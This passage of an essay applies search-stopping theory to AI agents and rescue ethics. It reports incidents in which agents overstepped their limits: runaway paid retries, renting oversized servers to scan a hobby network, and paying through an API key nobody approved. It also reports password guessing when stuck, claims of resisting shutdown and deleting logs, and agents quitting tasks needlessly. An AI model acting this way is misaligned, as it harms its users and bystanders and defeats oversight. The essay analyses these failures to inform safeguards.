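| GPT-5 | 12% | +0.33 | −0.06 |
| Qwen 3 32B, reasoning mode | 8% | +0.21 | +0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8% | +0.08 | +0.09 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 6% | +0.12 | +0.07 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | +0.12 | +0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | −0.04 | +0.03 |

The average loss of helpfulness looks small partly because several open models hardly ever quit and scored slightly higher than before. For the six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, helpfulness fell by an average of 0.10, while safety rose by 0.64. That looks like a good exchange in this test, where every situation was risky by design and an agent that quit was often right to do so, but an agent that quit 72% of ordinary tasks would be of little use. The test would need harmless versions of the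 same tasks, like the pairs in AgentAbstain, to show how often the prompt makes agents quit without good reason. It also didn't include models newer than GPT-5, which may need less prompting or respond to it differently.

### Asking a person instead

An agent that can't find a fact may be able to ask someone who knows it. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) worked out when it should. In their model, an agent needs one piece of information that may not be in the records, such as the latest delivery date a manager will accept. Each failed search lowers the probability that the records contain it, by the same formula used to update the probability of a lost ship's location.

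Suppose first that the agent has finished everything else and sent its question, but the person is busy. The stopping rule for a single place then applies, and R is the person's time plus the loss from waiting for their answer, both of which a successful search would save.

In one of the paper's examples, the records contain the information with probability 0.6, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. A search costs 0.1. An answer takes up 1 unit of the person's time, and each period of delay also costs 1. The person is free in half of all periods, so the agent waits two periods on average and R is 1 + 2 = 3. Another search is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 0.1/3, or about 3.3%. That chance is 4.3% after four failures and 2.2% after five, so the agent should stop searching after five failures and wait for the person.

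How soon the agent should ask depends on the penalty for interrupting the person. If the penalty is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask immediately and keep searching while it waits, withdrawing the question if it finds the answer. It should ask after one failed search if the penalty is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. As with the value of a target, a very large increase in the penalty adds only a few searches.

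Having other work to do can be a reason for an agent to ask sooner. In another of the paper's examples, a single search would settle whether the information is in the records, and there is a 50% chance it is. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if the search fails, so the person has to answer half the time. If the agent still has one unit of other work, it should ask at once and do that work while the person answers. The person then has to answer 75% of the time, but the total cost is lower than if the agent had searched first. How rarely an agent asks is therefore a poor way to judge it.

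When several agents rely on one person to answer their questions, the best order for two questions can depend on what else is waiting. In one of the paper's examples, task A is urgent but its missing fact is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its missing fact probably isn't. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A's question first. If there is also a task C that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B's question first while A's agent searches the records. A's agent will probably find the fact without help, which leaves the person time for C.

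Finding the best plan for many agents takes too much computation, so Wang and colleagues propose an approximation. It calculates each task's cost separately, then adds the extra cost of each pair of tasks sharing the person. In 864 artificial cases with three or four tasks, the average cost was 0.07% higher than that of the best possible plan. It was 18–31% lower than the average cost of three simple rules, such as searching once and then asking. The method needs estimates of how likely the records are to contain the information, how good each search is and how often the person is free. When the researchers introduced errors into these estimates, the average cost stayed within 1% of the best plan's, but the worst case was 10% above it.

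They also tried the policy with agents running on gpt-6.1-sol, which had to choose suppliers for four purchases. When the person was seldom free and searching was expensive, the policy cost 11% less on average than a version that ignored the sharing. The test covered only ten sets of purchases and the savings varied widely, though the model predicted a similar figure of 9%. The agents recognised all 91 successful searches and all 276 failed ones, but the policy decided when to stop, much as the harness did in the enforced rule.

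Chen and colleagues let coding agents decide when to stop by giving them a tool that ends the run and asks a person for help. They told the agents to use it for problems they could not fix. The share of runs that used up all their steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with an unsafe request after the agent had enough evidence fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. However, a few agents now asked for help with problems that would have gone away on a second try.

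Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool. For that model, the researchers had the harness detect the evidence and prompt the agent to review the remaining work. After they removed the obstacle, the model succeeded 21.8% of the time with the prompt and 7.6% without it. Agents' requests for help nearly always named the obstacle, but 36% only partly explained what the agent had already done and tested, so the person taking over might have to repeat some of the work.

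## Incidents with deployed AI agents

AI agents in ordinary use have run up large bills by repeating a step that keeps failing, by widening their task, and by acquiring resources out of proportion to the task's value. These failures need different safeguards, because a limit on retries won't stop an agent from renting a server it doesn't need, and an agent with a spending limit can still use the whole budget on work nobody asked for.

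### An accounting agent that kept retrying

A global financial-services company assigned an agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounting ledger and let it read and change the billing databases directly. The case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. Pogorelec (2026) covered the report for the trade press in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) retells the case in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*.

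The agent encountered a corrupted null value, a damaged version of the marker that databases use for missing data. The tool it called to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record instead of leaving it for a person, and each attempt set off a burst of paid requests to other software. It made more than 15,000 requests in under an hour, which cost about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions. Nobody had attacked or tricked the agent. Somebody eventually noticed the problem, but Churchill does not explain how.

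By the stopping rule for a single place, the agent retried for far longer than was reasonable. Each request cost a little over $3. Suppose that an attempt took ten requests and so cost about $33, that there was an even chance that retrying could fix the record at all, and that, if it could, each attempt would work half the time. The agent should then have stopped after four failures if a corrected record was worth $1,000, and after 14 if it was worth $1 million. At ten requests per attempt, it made about 1,500 attempts.

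An alert would have been a weak safeguard because the agent was spending more than $800 a minute, and a person who took ten minutes to respond would have lost another $8,000. Churchill therefore recommends checking a spending limit before each paid request and having the agent stop and call a person when it meets an error it cannot resolve.

An agent can also repeat work without hitting an error. A journalist at Semafor asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to revive an ambitious project on a computer at home. The agent reviewed the same data over and over while the journalist was overseas with a poor connection and not checking on it, at a cost of just under $500. Codex later generated an explanation that it had taken its prompt "too literally", but a model's explanation is weak evidence of what caused an earlier run to go wrong. A rule that stops an agent after a set number of failures would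 not have ended the loop if every review of the data succeeded.

### Renting servers to index a hobby network

DN42 is a network on which hobbyists practise the techniques used to run the internet's backbone. On 9 May 2026, an agent with the username JertLinc3522 asked its administrators for help with registering. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026), a first-hand account by a member of the network, reproduces the request, in which the agent wrote that its user wanted it to connect to DN42 and index the network. The agent had until the following week, when the key to its user's Amazon Web Services (AWS) account would expire.

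The volunteers told the agent to read the registration guide and ask its owner for the permission it lacked. Later that day it submitted a plan to scan the entire fd00::/8 address block every hour at 100 gigabits per second, according to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026). It also started five large AWS servers. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, reports that each had 48 processors and that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job.

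No number of servers could have carried out that plan as literally stated. The block contains 2^120 addresses, or about 10^36. At a billion addresses a second, which is faster than the planned connection could manage, a single pass would take about 4 × 10^19 years. The agent had increased its search effort when it needed a different method, because a useful index had to begin with a list of the addresses people use. One member pointed out that records of DN42's routes and a searchable registry might already provide much of that list, though they would not include individual machines.

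Oversized servers may not explain most of the bill. Cross writes that the agent's deployment kept failing, and that on each retry the agent created another set of servers instead of fixing the error. If so, each retry left behind servers that kept adding to the bill. Cross cites the operator as the source but mistakes Lan Tian for the operator, so this detail is less certain than the rest.

DN42's members may also have added to the cost. Lan Tian says they fed the agent misleading information, tried to trap it in endless text and set out to waste its AWS traffic. The people the agent ignored were strangers with no authority over it, although Cross says it "resisted shutdown". It stopped when the operator shut it down, about 24 hours after its first request.

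The bill was $6,531.30. AWS later reduced it to $1,894, and the operator asked for donations towards the cost. The agent's deadline limited its time but not its spending. At the first day's rate, a full week would have cost about $46,000.

### Finding another way to pay

In July 2026, the developer dev112 split a large image and video analysis job between ten Codex sessions and told each to keep working until its batch was complete. The sessions ran on a subscription with a fixed allowance. One session used up its allowance, but scripts it had written continued the work by calling OpenAI's models directly, which was billed per request. The scripts took the API key from a settings file in the agent's working folder.

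The developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026), is the most detailed first-hand account of these incidents and quotes the agent's transcript and billing records. In one day the scripts made 1,917 requests, which cost about $453. They could also switch to Google's Gemini, which billed the developer as well. The month's OpenAI bill was $812.47, even though the developer had set a $600 spending limit.

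The agent had a list of prohibitions, including one against using the ChatGPT website, but none mentioned paid requests because the developer had never considered using them. Codex's own log showed nothing unusual because the scripts ran as separate programs. The developer found the charges on the billing page, then disabled the keys, stopped the Codex processes and replaced the keys. OpenAI recorded usage only on 19 July, so the scripts may have finished before the developer intervened.

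According to the post, the agent wrote the scripts after reaching its limit. But by the developer's line numbers, the code for the scripts comes at the start of the 4,439-line transcript and the message about the limit comes at the end. The agent may therefore have begun making paid requests before it had used up its allowance. In either case, it chose a way to pay that nobody had approved.

Unlike the accounting agent, this one was making progress. It paid about 24 cents a request for work the developer wanted, and the results may have been worth the money. The developer said, "I don't mind an agent spending money; I mind it deciding to." The problem was that the agent had no authority to spend the money, so a rule that stops an agent after several useless results would not have helped.

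Another forum user had seen agents try one way of connecting to the code-hosting site GitHub after another until something worked. The developer thought this useful habit had probably caused the incident. A searcher whose method may be unable to detect its target should also switch to one that fails for different reasons. But the switch is only worthwhile if the searcher accounts for the new method's drawbacks, and here those fell on someone who didn't know about them. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment that guessed passwords when they were stuck went further than this agent, because they tried to get past a barrier instead of using access that was already open.

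### Tasks that grow

Another Codex user left a task running overnight and woke to find it had used 80% of a weekly allowance plus about $700. *Codex run consumed 80% pro-plan + $700 through recursive scope churn* describes an agent that kept improving a scanner. Each improvement changed which files the task had to cover, so the agent inventoried and verified everything again. It changed the task's scope five times and revised its work nine times.

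This resembles Bostrom's agent that endlessly rechecks its paperclips, except that this agent had a reason to recheck. It had changed the thing it was checking, so the earlier results no longer applied. Each step followed sensibly from the last, which makes it hard for an agent to notice during the task that the scope is widening. The user had authorised the original job and would probably have refused the ninth revision, but the agent never asked. If it had stopped at a fixed scope and listed possible improvements for the user, it would have avoided most of the extra work.

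### What the harness contributes

A harness can keep an agent running as well as stop it. Codex has a "goal mode" that restarts the model 0.03 seconds after it finishes a turn, according to Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* (2026). An agent waiting for a long job in this mode has to keep checking on it, and most of the models have no tool for pausing. At each check, the model rereads the conversation, which can run to hundreds of thousands of *tokens*, the short pieces of text that providers use to measure and bill usage. Each check therefore costs more as the conversation gets longer, even when nothing has changed.

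Relux Works, a consultancy, examined an archive of 3,808 sessions and found that the 52 in goal mode accounted for half of all the tokens the models read. People probably choose goal mode for their largest jobs, so some of that difference would exist without any waste. Still, when an agent checks the same job hundreds of times, the harness may be at fault, and a better model would not necessarily fix it. According to its status line, dev112's session was also in goal mode.

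Organisations can also let a failing project continue. Amazon spent $1.8 million using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to match author information with product listings, and the system failed. TechSpot, citing internal discussions that the Financial Times had reviewed, reports that the project went 860% over budget and that nobody noticed for five months. That overrun implies an original budget of about $190,000. The account doesn't suggest that the model chose to continue, so this is not a clear case of an agent failing to stop, but it cost 36 times as much as the accounting agent's loop. TNW's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* reports that Amazon's engineers are now building automatic limits on project spending.

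### How far to trust the accounts

The largest cost attributed to a single Codex user is also the least well supported. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent that turned one request to check a user interface into 826 further tasks. The $78,000 is an estimate, not a billed amount, and Cross says the agent deleted most of its logs. Without a statement from the user or OpenAI to compare it with, the story should carry no weight, especially since Cross also got the operator wrong in the DN42 case.

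In *Gpt-5.6*, on OpenAI's forum, a developer measured the model's reported and billed output tokens at about nine times the number it had generated. If that is right, a large token count may partly reflect an accounting error rather than a long search.

Several of the accounts come from companies that sell related products or services. Mandiant's report directs readers to Google's security products, and Relux Works offers to set up harnesses for clients. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, and Cyera sells a product for controlling agents. The cases may still be accurate, but these companies have little reason to look for agents that stopped properly. The forum posts have a different bias, since people write them after a shocking bill rather than a $5 loss.

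Calculating an incident rate would require knowing how many tasks agents undertake, and that number is changing fast. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that Codex's active users increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and that more than 10% of users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. If the chance of a runaway task had stayed the same for each user, incidents would still have risen more than fivefold.

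Billing records are also much more likely to show that an agent searched for too long than that it gave up too soon. In the experiments, one agent found 63% of the relevant documents and declared itself finished. When a deployed agent does this, the bill is small and the user is satisfied. The lack of public incidents is therefore no evidence that stopping too soon is rarer than searching for too long, or that it costs less in total.

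## Costs and harms that fall on other people

Suppose that in the standard example (p = 0.9, α = 0.3, R = 100, c = 2) each look also does harm h = 8 to other people, perhaps through noise over a village or load on a stranger's server. A searcher who ignores this harm still stops after 14 failures, while one who counts it compares the value of the next look with c + h = 10 and stops after 9.

After nine failures, the next look is worth 7.99 on average. That is more than the searcher's own loss of 2 from looking, but less than the combined loss of 10 to everyone, including the searcher. Stopping after 9 failures instead of 14 leaves the searcher worse off by 1.8 on average and other people better off by 4.8.

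| External cost per look | Failures before stopping if the searcher counts it | Average gain to everyone if the searcher counts it | Average gain to everyone if the searcher ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 80.6 | 80.6 |
| 2 | 12 | 72.1 | 71.9 |
| 8 | 9 | 48.6 | 45.6 |
| 18 | 5 | 15.0 | 1.8 |
| 25 | Never start | 0 | −28.9 |
| 50 | Never start | 0 | −138.4 |

Ignoring a small harm to other people does little damage. Once that harm, h, reaches 25, the search should not begin, and a searcher who overlooks this does most of the damage in the first few looks. A limit on failed looks is then the wrong safeguard, because it still allows the search to start.

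### What else the resources could do

A search can also harm people indirectly by using a ship, a helicopter or a team that they need. Its cost therefore includes the *opportunity cost*, which is what the same resources would achieve in their best other use. Spending on wages and fuel is a poor guide to opportunity cost. An idle ship can be sent out for little more than the price of its fuel, but sending a rescue team may leave no other team within reach of the next emergency.

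*Maximizing the Rate of Return*, another chapter of Ferguson's textbook on optimal stopping, shows how to value each day when one search follows another. Let Y be the gain from a search and T the time it takes, including the time needed to get to the next one. Over many searches, the average gain per day approaches E(Y)/E(T), where E is the expected value. Let λ be the highest rate that any stopping rule can achieve. No rule can make E(Y) − λE(T) greater than zero, because its rate would then be higher than λ, and the best rule makes it exactly zero. The team should therefore subtract λ from the gain for every day a search takes, along with the search's other costs.

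Suppose a team faces a long series of searches like the standard example, where each look takes a day and moving to the next search takes another. The team does best to give up each search after five failures, which earns it 17.2 a day. A sixth look would cost 2, plus the 17.2 the team could earn by spending that day on other searches, so the team should leave even though the target is still 60% likely to be there. If moving takes ten days, a day elsewhere is worth only 5.7, and the team should give up after ten failures. If it has nothing else to do, it should give up after 14.

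When a search uses public resources, continuing it harms whoever the team would otherwise have found next. Usually nobody can say who that is, and people disagree about whether this matters morally.

### Counting everyone alike

On one view, a cost or benefit counts the same whoever it falls on. The main argument is that people nobody can name are just as real as those on the news. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* (Sinclair, 2021) cites an estimate that the same health budget would gain 10 *quality-adjusted life-years* (QALYs) if spent on dialysis for kidney patients, and 1,197 if spent on campaigns to help people stop smoking. QALYs are years of life weighted by the person's health.

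Charlton (2021), in *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue*, examines a public body that has to make such choices, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which recommends which treatments the National Health Service in England should offer. In 2021 NICE generally accepted a cost of £20,000 to £30,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), but for certain very rare diseases it accepted up to £100,000, or £300,000 if the treatment did a great deal of good. Other research estimated that the health service spends between £5,000 and £15,000 to produce a QALY. Charlton concludes that for each QALY gained at the higher limits, other patients probably lose between 6 and 60.

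Adding up benefits can also give results that few people accept. In the early 1990s, Oregon officials ranked health services by cost-effectiveness, and surgery for appendicitis came just below dental caps. The surgery saves lives, but caps are so cheap that the small benefits of many caps matched the large benefit of one operation. The state reordered the list after the public and policymakers objected. A search authority using this method might leave a hiker on a mountain because the money could prevent toothaches for thousands of people.

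### People in danger and promises to their families

The medical ethicist Albert Jonsen coined the term *rule of rescue* in 1986 for the feeling that we must save someone who is about to die, even if the money would do more good elsewhere. One of his examples was that we "dispatch teams to search for the snowbound". According to Charlton, most definitions describe a rescuer who accepts a significant opportunity cost to provide a large benefit to an identifiable person in serious danger. Jonsen thought the rule morally important but worried that it was becoming a compulsion, "more instinctive than rational".

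Identifiability is the hardest part to defend. Sinclair imagines a panel that meets a patient and agrees to fund a drug. A week later, it refuses the same drug to a patient it has never met who has an identical condition. The second patient would rightly think this unfair. Similarly, a missing sailor whose photograph is in the newspapers has no better claim to a helicopter than one whose photograph isn't.

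Verweij (2015), in *How (Not) to Argue for the Rule of Rescue*, looks for support in Thomas Scanlon's theory that a moral principle must be one nobody could reasonably reject. Scanlon does not allow many small complaints to add up and outweigh one person's very serious one. This seems to favour rescue, because a trapped miner faces death, while each person whom better safety measures would protect faces only a slightly higher risk.

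But that comparison considers the risks before anyone knows who will suffer. Afterwards, some people will have died because the money was spent on the rescue, and their complaint is as strong as the miner's. By assumption there are more of them, and under Scanlon's theory numbers can decide between equally strong complaints. Verweij concludes that the theory supports the rule only if it can explain why the later complaints don't matter. Counting them also has strange results, because falling aircraft will eventually kill somebody on the ground, and that person's complaint would outweigh everyone else's wish to fly.

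Verweij finds a better argument in solidarity. In 2010, 33 miners were trapped 700 metres down in a Chilean mine for 69 days, and rescuing them cost between $10 million and $20 million. Their families wanted them rescued out of love, which other citizens could not fully share. But those citizens could treat the danger to the miners as a danger to the whole community. Abandoning the miners to fund more efficient safety measures would have damaged that community. Verweij admits that the argument depends on a shared identity and may favour people who are popular or local. The argument also doesn't justify spending everything on rescue.

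Australia rescued Tony Bullimore, a lone yachtsman whose boat capsized in the Southern Ocean in 1997, and a mining town's solidarity hardly explains why. Sinclair argues that people would have protested if a minister had refused the rescue because it cost 20% more per year of life than the usual limit for healthcare. Sinclair gives two reasons. The first is that rescue often helps people who would otherwise die young. The second is that sudden death leaves no time to say goodbye or put one's affairs in order, so an extra month is worth much more to someone who has had no warning. The second reason would apply even to elderly miners.

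These reasons concern people who may still be alive. Once the crew of the San Juan could not have survived, the remaining reasons to search were their families' wish to know what had happened and any promises officials had made to those families. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes theories on which people must keep their own promises even when breaking them would let them do more for people who hold promises from others. How much this requires depends on the promise. A government can promise to search a particular area properly and to explain why it stopped. If it promises to search until it finds the wreck, it may later have to choose between breaking its word and harming someone else.

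Giving extra weight to a person in danger acts like raising R. With an external cost of 8, making R ten times as large raises the limit from 9 failed looks to 16. Breaking a promise resembles Ross's penalty for quitting, which also adds to R. People who disagree strongly about the rule of rescue may therefore differ by only a few looks on when to stop searching a single place.

This no longer holds if the rule requires rescue whatever the consequences. *Harming patients by provision of intensive care treatment* points out that doctors can't predict with certainty who will survive. If their overriding aim is to prevent every avoidable death, they must therefore give every critically ill patient a trial of intensive care. Similarly, a search authority with that aim could never stop while there was any chance someone was alive.

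### Harms that finding the target cannot justify

Some people believe a searcher must not do certain things to a bystander, however much the target is worth. The encyclopedia describes one such limit, a right not to be used for other people's benefit without one's consent. This right explains why a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to give five others the organs they need. It still allows a bystander to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, since the five would be saved even if the one weren't there. By this test, a search leader may not force a diver into a dangerous wreck, because that uses the diver's body. Flooding a stranger's server with requests uses nobody's body, labour or talents, so a ban on it would have to rest on something else, such as property rights.

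Another limit depends on the difference between doing harm and allowing it. If a coast guard sends its only helicopter to one boat, it allows people in another to drown, but it doesn't drown them. Most people think it is permissible to throw the only rope to two swimmers instead of to a third. Someone who accepts strict limits on doing harm can therefore still weigh, in the ordinary way, the good that the same resources could do elsewhere.

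Critics reply that failing to prevent a death can be as bad as causing one if preventing it would have been easy. They also object that a person who refuses to do harm while the world gets much worse seems too concerned with staying blameless. *Deontological ethics* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011) notes that defenders of limits on doing harm disagree about whether those limits are absolute or can be broken to avoid a catastrophe.

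Searchers seldom know that a look will hurt someone, so a limit on harm has to cover risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* observes that a ban on any risk of killing an innocent person would forbid driving a friend to the airport. The limit could instead be a maximum probability, such as 0.1%, but this works badly when people repeat an action. If each look has a 0.05% chance of killing a bystander, a limit on each look would allow any number of looks. A limit on the whole search would allow two looks and forbid a third, but a searcher could evade it by calling the third look a new search.

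Some philosophers instead cap the value of good results. In the encyclopedia's example, saving lives can never be worth more than 100 in total, and killing an innocent person counts as a loss of 1,000. No benefit could then justify an act certain to kill an innocent person, but a large enough benefit could justify a risk of up to 10%, so small risks are weighed against benefits rather than ruled out. If R is 100, a look with a 0.8% chance of killing someone has an expected loss to other people of 8, and the search stops after nine failures.

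Under Sven Ove Hansson's test, which the encyclopedia quotes, exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Rescue flights over a fishing village probably pass, because the villagers may need rescuing themselves. The agent's plan to scan all of DN42 every hour would probably have failed, because its user stood to gain while the network's members would have carried the load. This test is more useful to a searcher than a fixed probability threshold, because the same small risk can be fair to one person and unfair to another.

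### Persistence when someone else pays

In *Grit*, Morton and Paul (2019) defend persistence for people who have hard goals, such as finishing a PhD or becoming a novelist, and who meet repeated setbacks and have other good options. Someone who switches whenever another option looks more promising will rarely achieve anything that takes years, because most such projects go through periods when they seem likely to fail.

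Morton and Paul argue that inconclusive evidence often allows more than one reasonable conclusion. Reasonable people can also differ in how much evidence they need before they change their minds, and their goals can influence how much they need. A student who has not chosen a subject might rule out English after one disastrous grade. Once she has committed to physics, a single bad exam should not be enough to make her quit. She should still change how she works, and if the bad results continue, she must eventually lower her expectations sharply.

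Being committed to a goal does not justify deluding oneself about the chance of reaching it. Morton and Paul give the example of an adult who has often tried and failed to run a mile in under ten minutes, then resolves to become a world-class runner. The new resolution does not change the evidence from the earlier attempts.

A searcher who knows p and α has no room for grit, because Bayes' rule gives a single answer. If p and α are estimates, the searcher might reasonably wait for several failures before revising them. A little grit of this kind protects against giving up too early, and the average loss is small. If the searcher in the standard example reconsiders only after every fifth failure, the search ends after 15 failures instead of 14, at an average loss of 0.03. With an external cost of 8, it ends after 10 instead of 9, and the average loss to everyone is 0.3.

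Marušić (2022), in *No Grit without Freedom*, compares a student who keeps submitting papers to a leading journal with a gambler who keeps playing a slot machine. Even if their odds are similar, the student's persistence seems reasonable and the gambler's doesn't. Marušić explains that the student's success depends partly on her own efforts. A search resembles both cases, because effort can't put a missing plane inside the search area, but a skilled searcher can find a better way to look. After 382 failed searches of the strandline at New Brighton, grit was a reason to try the dunes, as Vink did, rather than search the strandline again.

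Marušić also objects that Morton and Paul's account allows people more room for grit if they thought less about the evidence before committing. A searcher who worked out beforehand what 14 failures would mean has little excuse for reinterpreting them later. This supports setting a stopping rule in advance, at least when the searcher has good estimates.

Morton and Paul weigh the burdens on the person who persists: years of work, frustration and lost opportunities. They suggest less grit when failure would be devastating, as for a poor student who could lose all funding by staying in a class and failing it. The danger of ruining someone else should likewise be a reason to give up sooner. Morton and Paul's account can accommodate this, because they allow ethical concerns to help determine how strong the evidence must be before a person loses confidence. They also say that an impartial observer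 has no need to guard against despair, and so has no such reason to demand stronger evidence. A bystander therefore need not share the searcher's confidence, let alone accept harm because of it.

Radoilska (2023), in *Is Grit Irrational for Akratic Agents?*, disagrees about people with few resources. She argues that someone with an addiction, whose record of failure makes recovery look unlikely, needs more resistance to discouraging evidence. This is a good argument for persisting with one's own recovery, but it does not show that strangers should bear the burden of someone else's search.

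### Who should decide

People who considered only their own gains and losses would end the standard search at very different points. A family that loses nothing by the search and longs for an answer would never stop. The searcher would stop after 14 failed looks, and a bystander who loses 8 per look and gains nothing would not let the search begin. Someone who counted everyone's gains and losses would stop after 9 failed looks.

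The searcher usually knows most about how well the search is working. But the searcher has less reason to notice the harm to others, and may be too committed to judge the evidence as an outsider would. A funder can compare the search with other uses of the money, but may not bear the harm either. A funder that pays only if the search succeeds, as Malaysia does in the search for MH370, also has little financial reason to stop it.

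Decision-makers should hear from families about what a find would be worth, but they will hear mostly from one side. NICE invites patients and carers to describe life with a rare disease. Nobody can speak for the patients who lose out, because NICE does not know which treatments the health service will give up to pay for the drugs. By 2021 NICE had recommended all 13 drugs it had assessed under its programme for very rare diseases, though this doesn't prove that the testimony swayed it. Charlton complains that NICE says it cannot apply the rule of rescue, yet acts in line with it and never fully explains why. A search authority that gives extra weight to families should say how much and why.

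It makes sense to divide the decision among several people. The funder can set a budget, and the searcher can choose where and how to look within it. Someone with no stake in the result can estimate the chance of success. If money can repair the harm, the searcher can compensate the people affected. Paying them 8 per look would give even a selfish searcher a reason to stop after nine failures. Money can't repair a death, so anyone the search would seriously endanger should be able to refuse beforehand.

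Whoever makes the decision also needs the authority to make it. An agent may have no right to spend money on a search even if the search is worth it, as with the Codex session in which the agent found another way to pay.

Anyone who decides for others must also choose how cautious to be. According to its abstract on PhilArchive, Catherine Rioux's *Hope as a Source of Grit* traces perseverance partly to a hopeful attitude that includes a greater willingness to take risks. People may take that attitude toward their own risks, but Lara Buchak argues that a decision affecting someone else should follow that person's attitude to risk. Luc Bovens thinks it reasonable to be more cautious than the person would be. On either view, a searcher's own hopefulness does not justify putting a bystander at risk.

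### Pausing instead of ending the search

A searcher can often return to a place later but can't undo the harm a search has already done. So when people disagree about a search, or nobody knows how much harm it does, suspending it is often better than continuing it or ending it for good.

Suppose the external cost of 8 is an average of two possibilities: a 92% chance that the looks harm nobody, and an 8% chance that each one does 100 worth of damage that nobody would discover until later. A searcher who can't tell which is true should stop after nine failures. If the looks are harmless, up to five more would gain 13.4 on average. Pausing then to find out, perhaps by asking the server's owner, is therefore worth up to 12.3. Asking before the first look would have been worth up to 25.6, because it could have prevented all the damage.

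The right to resume has some value even when there is nobody to ask. If there is a one-in-four chance that someone will develop a harmless way to search, that right is worth about 3.3 after nine failures. It is worth keeping if storing the maps and records costs less than that. The searcher must also switch off anything that would keep causing costs or harm during the pause, such as rented servers.

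Pausing a search is a much worse choice when the target is changing. If a missing person has a 90% chance of surviving each interval between looks, a pause of five intervals reduces the chance that they are alive to 59%. Such a pause can do irreversible harm, so the searcher should keep it short or continue with a method that doesn't endanger others.

A suspension can also let officials avoid admitting they have given up, while families wait for a search that nobody intends to resume. Officials who suspend a search should state what evidence or new method would restart it, who will decide, and when that person will next review the case.
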